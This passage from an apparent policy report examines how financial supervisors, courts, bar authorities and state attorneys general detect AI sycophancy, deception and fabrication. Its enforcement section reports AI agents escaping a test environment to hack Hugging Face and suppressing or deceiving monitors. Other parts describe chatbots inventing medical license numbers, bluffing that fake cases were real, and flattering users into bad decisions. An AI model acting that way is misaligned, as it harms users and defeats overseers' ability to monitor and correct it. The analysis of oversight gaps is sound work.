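The British and American rules differ here by a few words. Under Britain's SS1/23, a model's output can be qualitative, so a paragraph of advice can count as model output. Canada's E-23 refers simply to "results" and expressly includes methods based on AI and machine learning. Singapore's central bank instead proposed guidelines for AI itself, so a bank there would not need to decide whether its chatbot is a "model."

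Suppose a large British bank applies SS1/23, which defines models broadly, to the customer-advice assistant. The bank lists the assistant in its model inventory with a named owner, and someone independent has to validate it. If the developer changes the model, the bank has a procedure for deciding whether to validate it again. An examiner can therefore ask for the file and question the person responsible. But the broad definition doesn't specify a test that would detect sycophancy. The validator in London has no better outcome variable than one in New York, and could fill the file with results from accuracy tests that a sycophantic assistant would pass.

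The Financial Conduct Authority's live testing comes closer to observing behavior. Firms test AI systems with real customers while the regulator and its technical partner help them decide what to measure. The regulator could suggest a paired test for sycophancy and see the results. But the program is voluntary, and a firm that suspects a problem with its assistant has some reason not to volunteer.

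An international standard may follow. Bowman (2026) said in *Opening remarks on Sound Practices for Artificial Intelligence* that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the largest economies, had consulted on sound practices for AI and planned to finalize them by the end of 2026.

### What securities and consumer supervisors can see

Securities regulators can get a record of the conversation, which the state medical board in the earlier example could not. American brokers generally have to keep their business communications for at least three years, and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), can demand them. FINRA treats a chatbot's messages to customers much like messages from an employee.

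FINRA's 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, goes further by suggesting that firms log prompts and outputs, record which version of a model they used and when, and have people check the outputs regularly. An examiner could then sort a broker's logged conversations by model version and see whether behavior changed after an update. The report also warns that an AI agent with a badly designed reward function may make decisions that harm investors, which comes close to describing an alignment failure. But the logging and review practices are only suggestions, and a broker could meet the basic record-keeping rules without logging the model version. Those rules also don't clearly cover an agent's working notes, which are the best evidence of deception.

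Rules about suitable advice supply part of the missing ground truth. A broker that recommends an investment to an ordinary customer must have a reasonable basis for believing that it is in the customer's best interest, given the customer's age, finances, goals and tolerance for risk. Suppose a broker's records describe a 68-year-old retiree who wants little risk and will need her savings in two years. She writes excitedly about putting half her savings into one biotech company, and the assistant tells her to go ahead. An examiner can see that this advice conflicts with her profile without knowing how the shares later perform.

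This check has two gaps. First, the rule applies to recommendations, so a broker could argue that the assistant only expressed enthusiasm for the customer's own idea. Second, the assistant may help write the profile. If it records the customer's risk tolerance as "aggressive" because she sounds keen, the advice will match the profile. An examiner would have to compare the profile with the original conversation, or with her earlier answers, to notice the problem.

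Brokers also review a share of their messages, often with software that searches for phrases such as "guaranteed return." Such searches can catch crude fraud but would usually miss true statements that were chosen selectively. As with the knee app, reviewers would find far more sycophancy if the software selected conversations in which the customer pushes for a particular answer.

Complaints are less useful. Brokers must report information about written customer complaints to FINRA every quarter. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) forwards complaints about banks and lenders to the companies and publishes many of them in a searchable database. But as with health chatbots, a customer is more likely to complain about an obvious error, such as a wrong fee, than about advice that agreed with her views.

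Complaints about financial advice also tend to rise when markets fall. Suppose an update in January makes an assistant more agreeable, thousands of customers buy risky shares, and prices rise until October. Few people will complain before prices fall, and by then many assistants and human advisers will be receiving complaints at once. A broker that had followed FINRA's suggestions could still identify the version that gave the advice, but the broker's examiners might not be able to test it, because the developer may already have retired it.

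## Can courts and legal regulators see more than fabricated citations?

Courts and bar authorities regulate lawyers and rarely have a reason to examine the software a lawyer uses. They have nothing like the FDA's device clearance or a bank's model inventory. But most lawsuits involve an opponent with a strong reason to look for mistakes, so invented cases are caught fairly often. Advice that a client receives in private doesn't get this kind of check.

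### The duties of the lawyer who signs

The American Bar Association writes model ethics rules that states adapt and enforce. Its ethics committee applied those rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024. The duty of competence requires lawyers to have a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and can't do. The duty of supervision requires managing lawyers to set policies for AI and train the staff who use it. The duty of candor to the court forbids false statements of law or fact and requires lawyers to correct any they have already made.

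How much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. In one of the committee's examples, a lawyer who has tested a tool on a small set of contracts and found its summaries accurate does not need to reread every contract in a larger set. This is reasonable until the vendor switches models. The committee told lawyers to keep up with changes in the technology, but a vendor may not announce such a switch.

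Newer court rules focus on the filing itself. Since June, the Supreme Court of Florida's *In re Amendments* (2026) has required everyone who signs a filing, including people without a lawyer, to represent that its legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited." The court also barred local courts from requiring disclosure of AI use, because their orders differed from court to court. *The New York State Unified Court System Has Adopted a New Rule* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which lawyers must check AI-assisted filings for fabricated material but need not disclose that they used AI.

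These rules are sensible for running a court, because a judge mainly needs to know whether the cited case exists. But without disclosure, the court may never learn which tool produced an error. England may require more disclosure for evidence. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026) reports that the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure there, has recommended that witnesses and experts declare AI use in preparing their statements and reports.

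Robert (2026) reports in *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* that the Bar's draft opinion proposes that AI agents should never take depositions, negotiate claims or do other work that calls for a lawyer's own judgment. This would keep an agent from settling a case by itself, but the lawyer could still ask the same model beforehand whether the offer was good.

ABA Model Rule 2.1 is the duty closest to a ban on sycophancy. It requires lawyers to be candid, and the official comment warns them not to withhold advice that a client won't like. No equivalent rule applies to a model that a client consults at home.

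### Why invented cases come to light

A citation is unusually easy to check because it gives a case name, a court and a year, which anyone can look up in a public record. *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in 2023, made the problem of fabricated citations famous. The opposing lawyers and the court could not find seven of the cases cited in a filing, and the judge ordered the lawyer to produce them. The lawyer asked ChatGPT, which supplied excerpts from the decisions it had invented. The judge described the legal analysis in one of these decisions as "gibberish."

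The leading English ruling is the High Court's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025). A homeless man sued a London council for temporary housing. On February 4, 2025, the council's solicitor wrote to the man's lawyers to say he could not find five of the cases they had cited. Two weeks later, after further searches, he told them the cases did not exist. One citation used the number of a real decision about a charity's business rates. By early April, a judge had ordered the barrister and the law center that hired her to pay the council £2,000 each.

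The barrister denied using AI, and the judge said he could not determine whether she had. When the High Court reviewed her conduct in June, it saw two possibilities, that she had deliberately cited fake cases or that she had used AI and lied about it. Either would be contempt of court, so the court could assess her conduct without deciding whether she had used AI. It referred her to her regulator instead of starting contempt proceedings.

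The court also considered an £89.4 million claim against Qatar National Bank, in which the client had done his own legal research with public AI tools and his solicitor had used it without checking. Eighteen of the 45 citations were to cases that did not exist, including a decision attributed to the judge who was reading the filing.

Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, keeps the main database of court decisions that found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It also includes a few decisions that discussed an unconfirmed allegation. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports a total of 2,334 as of November 23, 2026. The quarterly number fell from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by that date and would reach about 200 at the same pace.

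That fall will probably shrink as Charlotin finds more decisions. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave the total as 712 at the end of December 2025. The four figures for 2026 add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 decisions from earlier years, so he must have added about 230 of those after that count.

Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline, and thinks hallucinations are not a major problem for the courts. He may well be right, but lawyers may also be checking more carefully, or judges may have tired of writing about the subject. The count doesn't show how much each of these contributed. It also leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed, which Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) describes as the real danger.

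### What a sanction proves

Courts have been good at noticing invented cases, and Charlotin's database contains enough of them to show a pattern. But courts have done much less to trace the cause. Of 50 entries in the database from late April and early May 2026, only four identify a tool, and one of those lists "Claude or ChatGPT." None includes a model version. In most of the other 46, the court only implied that AI was involved. If an update made one developer's model twice as likely to invent cases, the total could rise without anyone being able to tell which model was responsible.

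Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) describes a proposal to make American courts report AI-related sanctions to a central office. This would produce a better count of sanctions. It would help more with detecting alignment failures if the reports also included the product, the date of the conversation and, where the lawyer could find it, the model version.

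A sanction proves that a lawyer put something false before the court without checking it. The lawyer would deserve much the same penalty if a trainee had made up the case, a comparison the High Court itself drew. According to AEI's *A ceaseless struggle stopping attorneys from citing fake AI generated content*, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit similarly held in *United States v. Farris* (2026) that lawyers must verify their citations whatever tools they use. This is a good rule for lawyers because it leaves them no excuse, but it also means the court doesn't need to find out why the model went wrong.

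*Mata* contains better evidence of an alignment failure than the fake citations, which were probably ordinary errors. The lawyer gave the court screenshots of ChatGPT responses stating that the cases were real and could be found in standard legal databases. That version of ChatGPT had no access to those databases, so the assurance was at least a bluff. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and had no reason to investigate the bluff further, whereas a regulator responsible for models would have started with the screenshots.

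In one English criminal case, the court learned what instructions a user had given the model. A police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a victim's mother and asked for a statement that would make a judge weep and achieve the highest sentence, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). The judges said no officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way. But Copilot had apparently done as the officer asked, so this was misuse rather than an alignment failure.

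Courts have more trouble with false accounts of real cases than with invented ones. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in his filing did not exist. His correction removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. The court ordered the lawyer, who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, to pay $2,500. Finding such errors requires reading the decision and comparing it with the argument, which takes far longer than looking up a case name. Judges also disagree about how seriously to treat them. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* reports that the majority of one appeals court responded to false quotations and citations with a reminder to be careful, while a dissenting judge wanted sanctions.

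Courts increasingly expect opposing lawyers to do some of this checking. An ABA Journal report from June 2026, which Currier quotes on an ethics blog, describes judges' frustration with lawyers who fail to catch their opponents' AI errors. Such checking should expose more false statements of law, but lawyers see only what their opponents file.

### What tests of legal AI tools have found

Legal publishers sell research assistants that are supposed to avoid invented cases. Most use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a legal database and a language model writes an answer from the results. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites Magesh and colleagues' *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), which found that such tools still hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions.

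Magesh and colleagues put about 200 questions to products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong about the law or the facts, or if the source it cited did not support it. Many of these failures therefore involved real cases, and searching for the case name would not have revealed them. GPT-4 without a legal database hallucinated on 43% of the questions, more than any of the products.

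Some of the questions contained a deliberate mistake. One asked why Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had dissented from the Supreme Court's decision legalizing same-sex marriage, when she had in fact joined the majority. One product accepted the premise and added more false information. The researchers list sycophancy among the causes of errors, but they could not distinguish it from a lack of knowledge because they did not also ask the same questions without the mistakes.

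They ran these tests in 2024, and the companies have since changed their products, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a lawyer would get today. The evidence from 2026 is less direct. *DLawBench* found weak legal reasoning even in the best general-purpose model, but it did not cover the publishers' products. Fabricated citations still appear in filings by lawyers who used professional tools. In the sample from Charlotin's database, four entries name a tool, and three of those name a LexisNexis product or Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel. These entries don't provide an error rate, and a lawyer in trouble has some reason to mention having used a respected tool. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that the people caught had most often used chatbots.

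Lawyers can't rely on vendors' marketing claims about hallucinations. Charlotin compared vendors' past and present claims and found that most had overclaimed and later backtracked, at least implicitly, according to beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026). He has also built an automatic reference checker. If such checkers work well, invented citations may become rare in filings, but that would be little evidence that the models had become more honest or less sycophantic.

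### Advice that no judge reads

Suppose a woman sues her former employer for $100,000. She has a 30% chance of winning, a trial would cost her $20,000, and the employer offers $25,000 to settle. On average a trial would leave her with 0.30 × $100,000 − $20,000 = $10,000, so she should take the offer. She tells an AI assistant how badly the company treated her, which estimates her chances at 60%. A trial now appears to be worth $40,000, so she turns the offer down.

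The assistant's bad estimate costs her $15,000 on average, although every case it cited may be real. She will probably blame the judge if she loses, and if she wins, which will happen three times in ten, she will think the assistant was right. The court sees a weak case go to trial, as happened long before AI.

A sycophantic assistant could also tell a tired client who wants the dispute to end that a poor settlement offer is fair. If she accepted it, her case would leave the court's list and no judge would consider the advice.

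The claim against Qatar National Bank shows how little a court may learn about this kind of failure. The client said he had been completely confident in the material he found, some of which came from AI tools. A barrister had advised against the application, but the client's side made it anyway and lost. The court did not investigate whether the AI had encouraged him or he had been determined from the start, because it was concerned with the lawyers' conduct. An appendix to the ruling quotes a tax tribunal's warning that material from AI tools "raises the expectations of litigants."

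In an American lawsuit, the insurer Nippon Life alleges that ChatGPT pushed a woman seeking disability benefits to breach a settlement and file dozens of pointless motions, according to a March 2026 ABA Journal report that Currier quotes. The insurer noticed because it had to respond to the motions. It would have had no reason to complain if ChatGPT had persuaded her to accept too little money.

Courts can sometimes obtain people's conversations with chatbots. A federal court in New York ruled that one person's chatbot conversations were not privileged, according to i24NEWS's *Courtroom 'hallucinations'* (2026). Privilege normally keeps conversations between a client and a lawyer secret, so this ruling could let an opponent demand the chat logs. Those logs would be much better evidence of sycophancy than a filing. But they would come only from people involved in disputes, and the opponent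 would search them for damaging admissions, not signs of flattery by the model.

Bar authorities have even less reach when people who use AI represent themselves, as in 28 of the 50 database entries. A judge can warn or penalize them, but they have no license to suspend and no firm whose policies a regulator could examine. Courts and public bodies aren't collecting the missing information either. *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"* (Jones, 2026) describes a review which found that they measure the efficiency of AI in the justice system, but not whether it helps people with their legal problems.

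A law firm could test some of this advice against results, much as a bank tests a credit score. Suppose the firm records its assistant's estimates, and the average predicted chance of winning is 60% across 100 cases that go to trial. If the estimates are accurate, the firm should win about 60, give or take ten, so winning 30 would mean they were far too optimistic. This works less well in practice because most civil cases settle, and those that reach trial aren't typical. The firm would also need paired questions to tell sycophancy from general optimism.

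### When a regulator approves the service

In a few places, a legal regulator authorizes a business that provides legal services through AI. (Companies that sell legal software without such approval may instead have to answer to consumer regulators, as DoNotPay did to the Federal Trade Commission.)

In 2025, England's Solicitors Regulation Authority authorized Garfield AI, the country's first law firm to deliver its services through AI. Garfield helps small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. It writes to the debtor, prepares the claim and guides the client up to trial. The regulator asked how the firm would check quality, protect confidential information and avoid conflicts of interest. The system can't propose case law, which removes the main source of fabricated citations, and it needs the client's approval before each step. Named solicitors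 remain responsible for its output.

The approval requirement protects clients from an agent that acts on its own, but it's a weak defense against sycophancy. A builder might be owed £4,000 by a customer who complains that the roof leaks. If the assistant plays down the complaint because the builder is angry about it, the builder will gladly approve the claim. A solicitor who reads the whole exchange might notice the omission. At launch, Garfield's co-founder planned to check every output and later move to checking samples. As in Utah's medical pilots, a fault introduced by an update would be easier to miss after that change.

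Since 2020, Utah's Supreme Court has run a program that can let businesses offer legal help through nonlawyers or software under the supervision of its innovation office. Participants report on the services they provide and the complaints they receive. The office looks for three kinds of harm to customers: getting a wrong or inappropriate legal result, failing to use their rights because of ignorance or bad advice, and buying a service they didn't need. Sycophantic advice could cause any of these, but complaints might not reveal it, as with health chatbots. If one customer in 1,000 complains and a company serves 1,000 people a month, an update that doubled the complaint rate would add about one complaint a month.

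Arizona has licensed law firms with nonlawyer owners since 2021. Its Supreme Court examines the owners and requires each firm to have a compliance lawyer. A firm built around AI can apply. The license covers the business rather than a particular model, so a new model version doesn't by itself require a new license.

None of the three programs appears to require running a fixed set of test conversations before and after each model update. But the records of a service like Garfield could reveal some changes in behavior after an update, because it handles many similar disputes and each one ends in a payment, a settlement, a judgment or an abandoned claim. Suppose 60% of such a firm's clients settle before filing a claim, and an update makes the assistant more combative, so that only 50% do. By the formula used for the clinic's regression test, the firm would need about 385 disputes under each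 version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. At 100 disputes a week, it would take about four weeks to collect enough disputes under the new version.

A regulator could ask for these figures without reading any conversations, as long as the firm recorded which model version handled each dispute. The figures would not show whether the change was bad for clients, since some may have been settling for too little before. Debtors might also have had less money to offer that month. To find out, a solicitor would have to read a sample of disputes from before and after the update, and the firm would have to rerun some of them with the client's opinion removed.

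## What have the first enforcement actions detected, and how?

Officials have so far detected false advertising more often than model misbehavior. In the best-known public actions between 2024 and November 2026, they relied mostly on companies' marketing, harm that families or journalists had already reported, or companies' own disclosures. As far as public accounts show, only Pennsylvania's medical board built its case on a state investigator's conversation with a model.

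Most of the states' claims about these models are still unproven. A complaint gives one side's account, and none of the 2026 suits appears to have reached a judgment on the facts. The 2024 cases ended in settlements, so no court tested their evidence either.

### Early cases about marketing

In March 2024 the SEC settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, over false claims about AI. Delphia had told the public that it used its clients' personal data in an algorithm that helped choose investments. When SEC examiners asked about this in 2021, the company told them it had never built such an algorithm, but it kept making similar claims until 2023. It paid $225,000. Global Predictions paid $175,000, partly for calling itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor," a claim it could not substantiate. Neither company admitted or denied the SEC's findings.

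A domain regulator found Delphia's problem through an ordinary examination. But the problem was that Delphia had not built its algorithm, which an examiner can discover by asking to see it. If Delphia had built one that simply favored shares its clients already liked, showing it to the examiner would have satisfied the same request.

Texas's September 2024 settlement with Pieces Technologies dealt more directly with a model's behavior. Pieces sells software that uses generative AI to summarize patients' conditions for hospital staff, and it had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The state attorney general alleged that such figures were probably inaccurate and therefore deceptive. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. For five years it must explain how it calculates any error rate it advertises, or have an independent auditor assess the product.

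Texas could doubt the advertised error rate without knowing the true one. By the rule of three, a company would need to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors to support a rate below 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence. At five minutes per summary, this would take 25,000 hours, or one person more than 12 years of full-time work. The state did not publish its own estimate of the error rate. A hallucination in a summary would also normally be an error rather than an alignment failure.

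The same month, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced its case against DoNotPay, which sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer." According to the FTC's complaint, the company had never tested whether its AI's work was as good as a human lawyer's. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence, and the FTC made the order final in early 2025. The settlement did not establish how good the legal advice had been.

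Advertising law is convenient for regulators because they can compare a company's claim with its evidence without needing access to the model. But it works only against a company that makes a definite claim. If a bank describes its assistant as "friendly and helpful," and the assistant encourages customers in a friendly tone to take second mortgages, the description may not be false enough for regulators to penalize the bank.

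### Forty-two attorneys general write to 13 companies

State officials have also objected to how models behave, not just to how companies advertise them. On December 9, 2025, attorneys general from 42 states and territories wrote to 13 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Character Technologies, about "sycophantic and delusional outputs," Inside Investigator reported. (An attorney general is a state's chief legal officer and enforces consumer law across all sectors, so is not a domain regulator.)

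The officials defined a sycophantic output as one that single-mindedly pursues human approval, for example by flattering the user, fueling anger or urging impulsive actions. Much of this wording repeats OpenAI's account of what went wrong with its GPT-4o update that April. Users had already noticed the failure, and OpenAI had already explained it, when the officials described it.

Their definition of "delusional" covers any output that is false or likely to mislead. An outdated drug dose, an invented court case and a trading agent's dishonest summary would all qualify. That may be reasonable in consumer law, since a false statement can hurt people whatever its cause. But a company could sharply reduce its model's "delusional outputs" by adding a better search tool, without making the model less deceptive.

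The evidence came mostly from news reports and parents' complaints. Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General* describes most of the incidents as already heavily publicized. In one, a bot told the user of a child's account to stop taking prescribed mental health medication and explained how to hide this from the parents. This was a single conversation, and published accounts of the letter mention no tests by the states, failure rates or model versions.

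The attorneys general asked for much of what was missing. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild, they asked for safety tests with published results, procedures for recalling a model, and independent audits that state and federal regulators could review. They also asked the companies to publish timelines for detecting and responding to bad outputs. Fox Rothschild warns that businesses could be liable even if they only deploy a chatbot.

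The companies had until January 16, 2026, to commit to changes. They do not appear to have published formal replies, so outsiders can't tell which demands each company accepted. According to Gizmodo, such joint letters have no legal force, but they put companies on notice and can make a later lawsuit more persuasive. At least seven of the states that signed have since sued an AI company.

### Pennsylvania questions a chatbot psychiatrist

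Since February 2026, a Pennsylvania task force has been looking for chatbots that pose as licensed professionals (White 2026, *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*, Spotlight PA). On May 1 the state sued Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, a site where people invent characters and chat with them.

The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes the test. An investigator opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and chose a character named Emilie, whose profile said that it was a doctor and the user was its patient. He wrote that he felt sad, empty, tired and unmotivated. The character mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. It claimed to have studied medicine in London and to be registered in Britain. When the investigator asked whether it was also licensed in Pennsylvania, it said yes and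 gave a license number.

The state licenses doctors, so it could check the license number in its own records, and the number was not valid. The check took little effort and required no help from the company. Under Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act, the state has to prove only that the company practiced medicine, or claimed to be authorized to, without a license, and doesn't have to show that anyone was hurt.

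It is less clear what kind of failure the investigator found. The model may have been playing a role, since a user had created a fictional psychiatrist and a psychiatrist would claim to have a license. It may have been deceptive, if it was answering a person who sincerely wanted to know whether the doctor was real. There is also a hint of sycophancy, because the character mentioned only its British registration until the investigator suggested Pennsylvania.

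Pennsylvania has no legal need to test further, but a paired test could help separate these explanations. The investigator could ask Emilie in 50 new conversations whether it was licensed in a particular state, naming a different state each time. In another 50 new conversations, he could ask only where it was licensed. If the character said yes to nearly every state but rarely named one when asked the open question, the leading question was producing the claim. He could also say that he was no longer role-playing and ask whether a real doctor was answering.

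Even one conversation can be evidence of a pattern. If Emilie claimed a Pennsylvania license in fewer than 5% of such conversations, a single attempt would have had less than a 5% chance of producing the claim. But this holds only if the investigator reported his first attempt. If he had tried 60 characters that each made the claim 5% of the time, he would have had about a 95% chance of getting at least one false license. The petition doesn't give the number of attempts. However, Pennsylvania announced that other characters had also claimed to be licensed medical professionals, so Emilie's claim was probably not a fluke.

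According to the state, users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times by April 17. That figure doesn't show how many people the character told about a license. Users have created more than 18 million characters on the site, and one test is little evidence about the rest.

The investigator also used his official email address, so a company that wanted to treat officials differently could have recognized him. Nothing suggests that Character Technologies did, but an ordinary address would have removed the doubt.

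### Reporters repeat the test

Spotlight PA soon ran the same test on other sites. It drew up a list of ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots, then reported that characters on five sites (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) had given false Pennsylvania license numbers when asked. The reporter chose an existing doctor character or, where necessary, wrote a description to generate one, then listed some symptoms and asked for a diagnosis.

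Where the reporter had written the description, the chatbot was partly following instructions. Still, the repetition makes it unlikely that the problem came from one careless company. A newsroom finished it within about five weeks of the state's suit. Replika and Nomi AI had also been among the companies that received the attorneys general's letter six months earlier.

According to the law firm Dechert, Character Technologies argues that no user could reasonably rely on what its characters claim, because they are fictional and every chat carries a prominent disclaimer. This is a good defense when the user is playing a patient in a game, but a weaker one when someone describes real symptoms and asks directly about a license. In May 2026 the New York Senate passed a bill that would stop chatbot operators from avoiding liability merely by telling users they are talking to a machine, though the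 state Assembly still had to consider it. Pennsylvania's case appears to be pending.

Other medical boards could use this method, and could test for more than false license claims. An investigator could run a paired test for sycophancy on ChatGPT, using cases like the swollen calf, and probably finish within a week. Applying the law would be harder, because overly agreeable advice is not obviously the same offense as inventing a license number.

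### Nine more states and Florida sue OpenAI

Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI around the beginning of June 2026, according to *Florida Sues OpenAI, Cites 'Litany of Harms' Caused by ChatGPT* (Giga.law). *OpenAI is facing investigation from a group of state attorneys general* (Moon, 2026) reported that a coalition of attorneys general asked the company for documents later that month. On October 14, eight states filed their own suits: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Texas sued on October 26 over what it calls deceptive safety marketing and a failure to protect young users, according to *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors* (Kite, 2026).

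The October 14 suits rely on consumer protection law. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). Iowa also alleges that the chatbot pretends to be agreeable and compassionate while preying on vulnerable people, which is close to an accusation of sycophancy. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from sharing information with their parents.

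Families noticed at least some of these problems before the states did. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports that Iowa's petition cites private lawsuits by parents whose children died after talking with ChatGPT. In one lawsuit, the parents say the chatbot told their son that a fatal combination of drugs was safe. News accounts of the states' eight suits do not mention any test conversations by the states, although the full complaints may describe some.

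*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) points out that the eight suits share the same lawyers and contain large identical passages, so they should not be counted as eight separate discoveries. If the shared text relies on a misleading transcript, all eight suits repeat the error.

OpenAI replied that ChatGPT has protections for teenagers and that the company wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules. It added that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. That average can conceal the users the states are worried about. If 99% of teenagers used ChatGPT for 12 minutes a day and 1% used it for four hours, the average would be about 14 minutes.

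The states can win without proving how often ChatGPT flatters users, because their main argument is that OpenAI misled the public about safety. If they win, a court could order clearer warnings, and OpenAI could comply without changing the model. Many of the conversations the states cite may have involved older models, so an order about ChatGPT's current behavior should rest on new tests.

### California and the agents that escaped

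The states that sued OpenAI in October also complained about its "cyberhacking agents" (Associated Press, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026). California's case was entirely about those agents. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on November 16 (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

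The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part and that the attack lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned what had happened only when Hugging Face told it. California alleges that the company ignored or missed earlier signs that its agents were escaping. In the UK AISI incident that same month, the institute's own security staff at least saw the unusual traffic.

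The state claims unfair competition, which covers misleading statements about safety, and public nuisance, an old doctrine that covers dangers to the public as a whole, such as a factory polluting a river. Bonta wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices he calls risky.

This suit contains the most direct accusation of deception, with Bonta alleging that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior." Much of his support comes from OpenAI. According to Boone, Bonta notes that the company reported in October that agents working inside it had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and that a month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

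California also tried to get evidence that OpenAI had not published. According to Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*, Bonta disclosed on October 1 that he had served the company with a subpoena, a legal order to hand over evidence. He alleges OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. But he also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

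If that is accurate, no outside test could have revealed it. But it is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran and what it counted as losing control. Eighty incidents would be a rate of 1% in 8,000 tests but 0.001% in 8 million.

OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. It says it has published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office. None of California's allegations has gone to trial.

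The case provides little evidence about products in banks or clinics, because the agents ran on experimental models and, according to the state, OpenAI leaves out or removes safeguards when it tests them. A bank supervisor would have had no contact with those models. Bonta's earlier meetings with OpenAI don't seem to have given him much warning either. Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (September 2025) reported that he was encouraged by a talk with the company's chief executive, though the talk was about children's safety.

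### The actions side by side

| Action | What first drew attention | Did officials test the model? | Alleged wrong | Time taken | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC: Delphia | Examiners' questions | None reported | False claims about using AI | More than two years from examination to order | Settled in March 2024 |
| SEC: Global Predictions | Apparently its marketing | None reported | False claims about using AI | Under 15 months from the claims to the order | Settled in March 2024 |
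| Texas: Pieces | Advertised error rates | None reported | Deceptive claims about accuracy | Not public | Settled in September 2024 for five years |
| FTC: DoNotPay | Apparently its marketing | None reported | Claims without evidence | Under five months from announcement to final order | Final order in 2025 |
| Letter from 42 attorneys general | News reports and parents' complaints | None reported | Possible violations of existing state laws | Over seven months after the GPT-4o update | No legal force; deadline passed in January 2026 |
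| Pennsylvania: Character.AI | A state task force's search | Yes | Practicing medicine without a license | About three months from task force to suit | Appears to be pending |
| Eight states: OpenAI | At least partly families' lawsuits | None reported | Violations of consumer protection law | Ten months after the letter | Pending |
| California: OpenAI | Hugging Face's warning to OpenAI | None reported | Unfair competition and public nuisance | Under four months after OpenAI's announcement | Pending |

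Officials acted fastest when they had a clear record to check or the company had already confirmed the event. Pennsylvania had its license register, and California had OpenAI's announcement. Nobody had a comparable record for sycophancy. In these actions, officials have not published a rate of harmful agreement, whether or not the user stated an opinion, or publicly traced a failure to a particular update.

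Only the SEC's and Pennsylvania's cases came from domain regulators. The FTC and the attorneys general brought the others. They can act against a company in any sector, so their powers suit a general-purpose model better than a medical board's do. But they have fewer specialists who would recognize a subtly bad dose or an unsuitable mortgage. They found the most dramatic harms, such as deaths and a cyberattack, perhaps because those are easier for generalists to notice.

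### Is it enough to deter?

One reply is that enforcement doesn't have to detect every failure. Police catch only some speeding drivers, but the risk of a fine slows many others. A few large penalties might likewise persuade developers to look for sycophancy and deception themselves, and they have far better tools than regulators for doing so.

How well fines deter developers depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose a more agreeable model earns its developer an extra $20 million, and a state would fine the company $100 million if it could prove that the model misled people. If the chance of proof is 50%, the expected fine is $50 million, which is more than the company gains from flattery. If the chance is 5%, the expected fine is only $5 million, and the company still comes out ahead. The chance of proof is high for false advertising because everyone can read an advertisement, but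 it is probably low for sycophancy.

A large enough penalty can make up for rare detection. Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay $18 billion to settle the states' claims about children's safety on its platforms, as Levy reports. Even a 1% chance of a penalty that size is an expected loss of $180 million. This deterrence argument is strongest for the largest companies, which can pay such sums, and weaker for a small company that could go bankrupt before paying.

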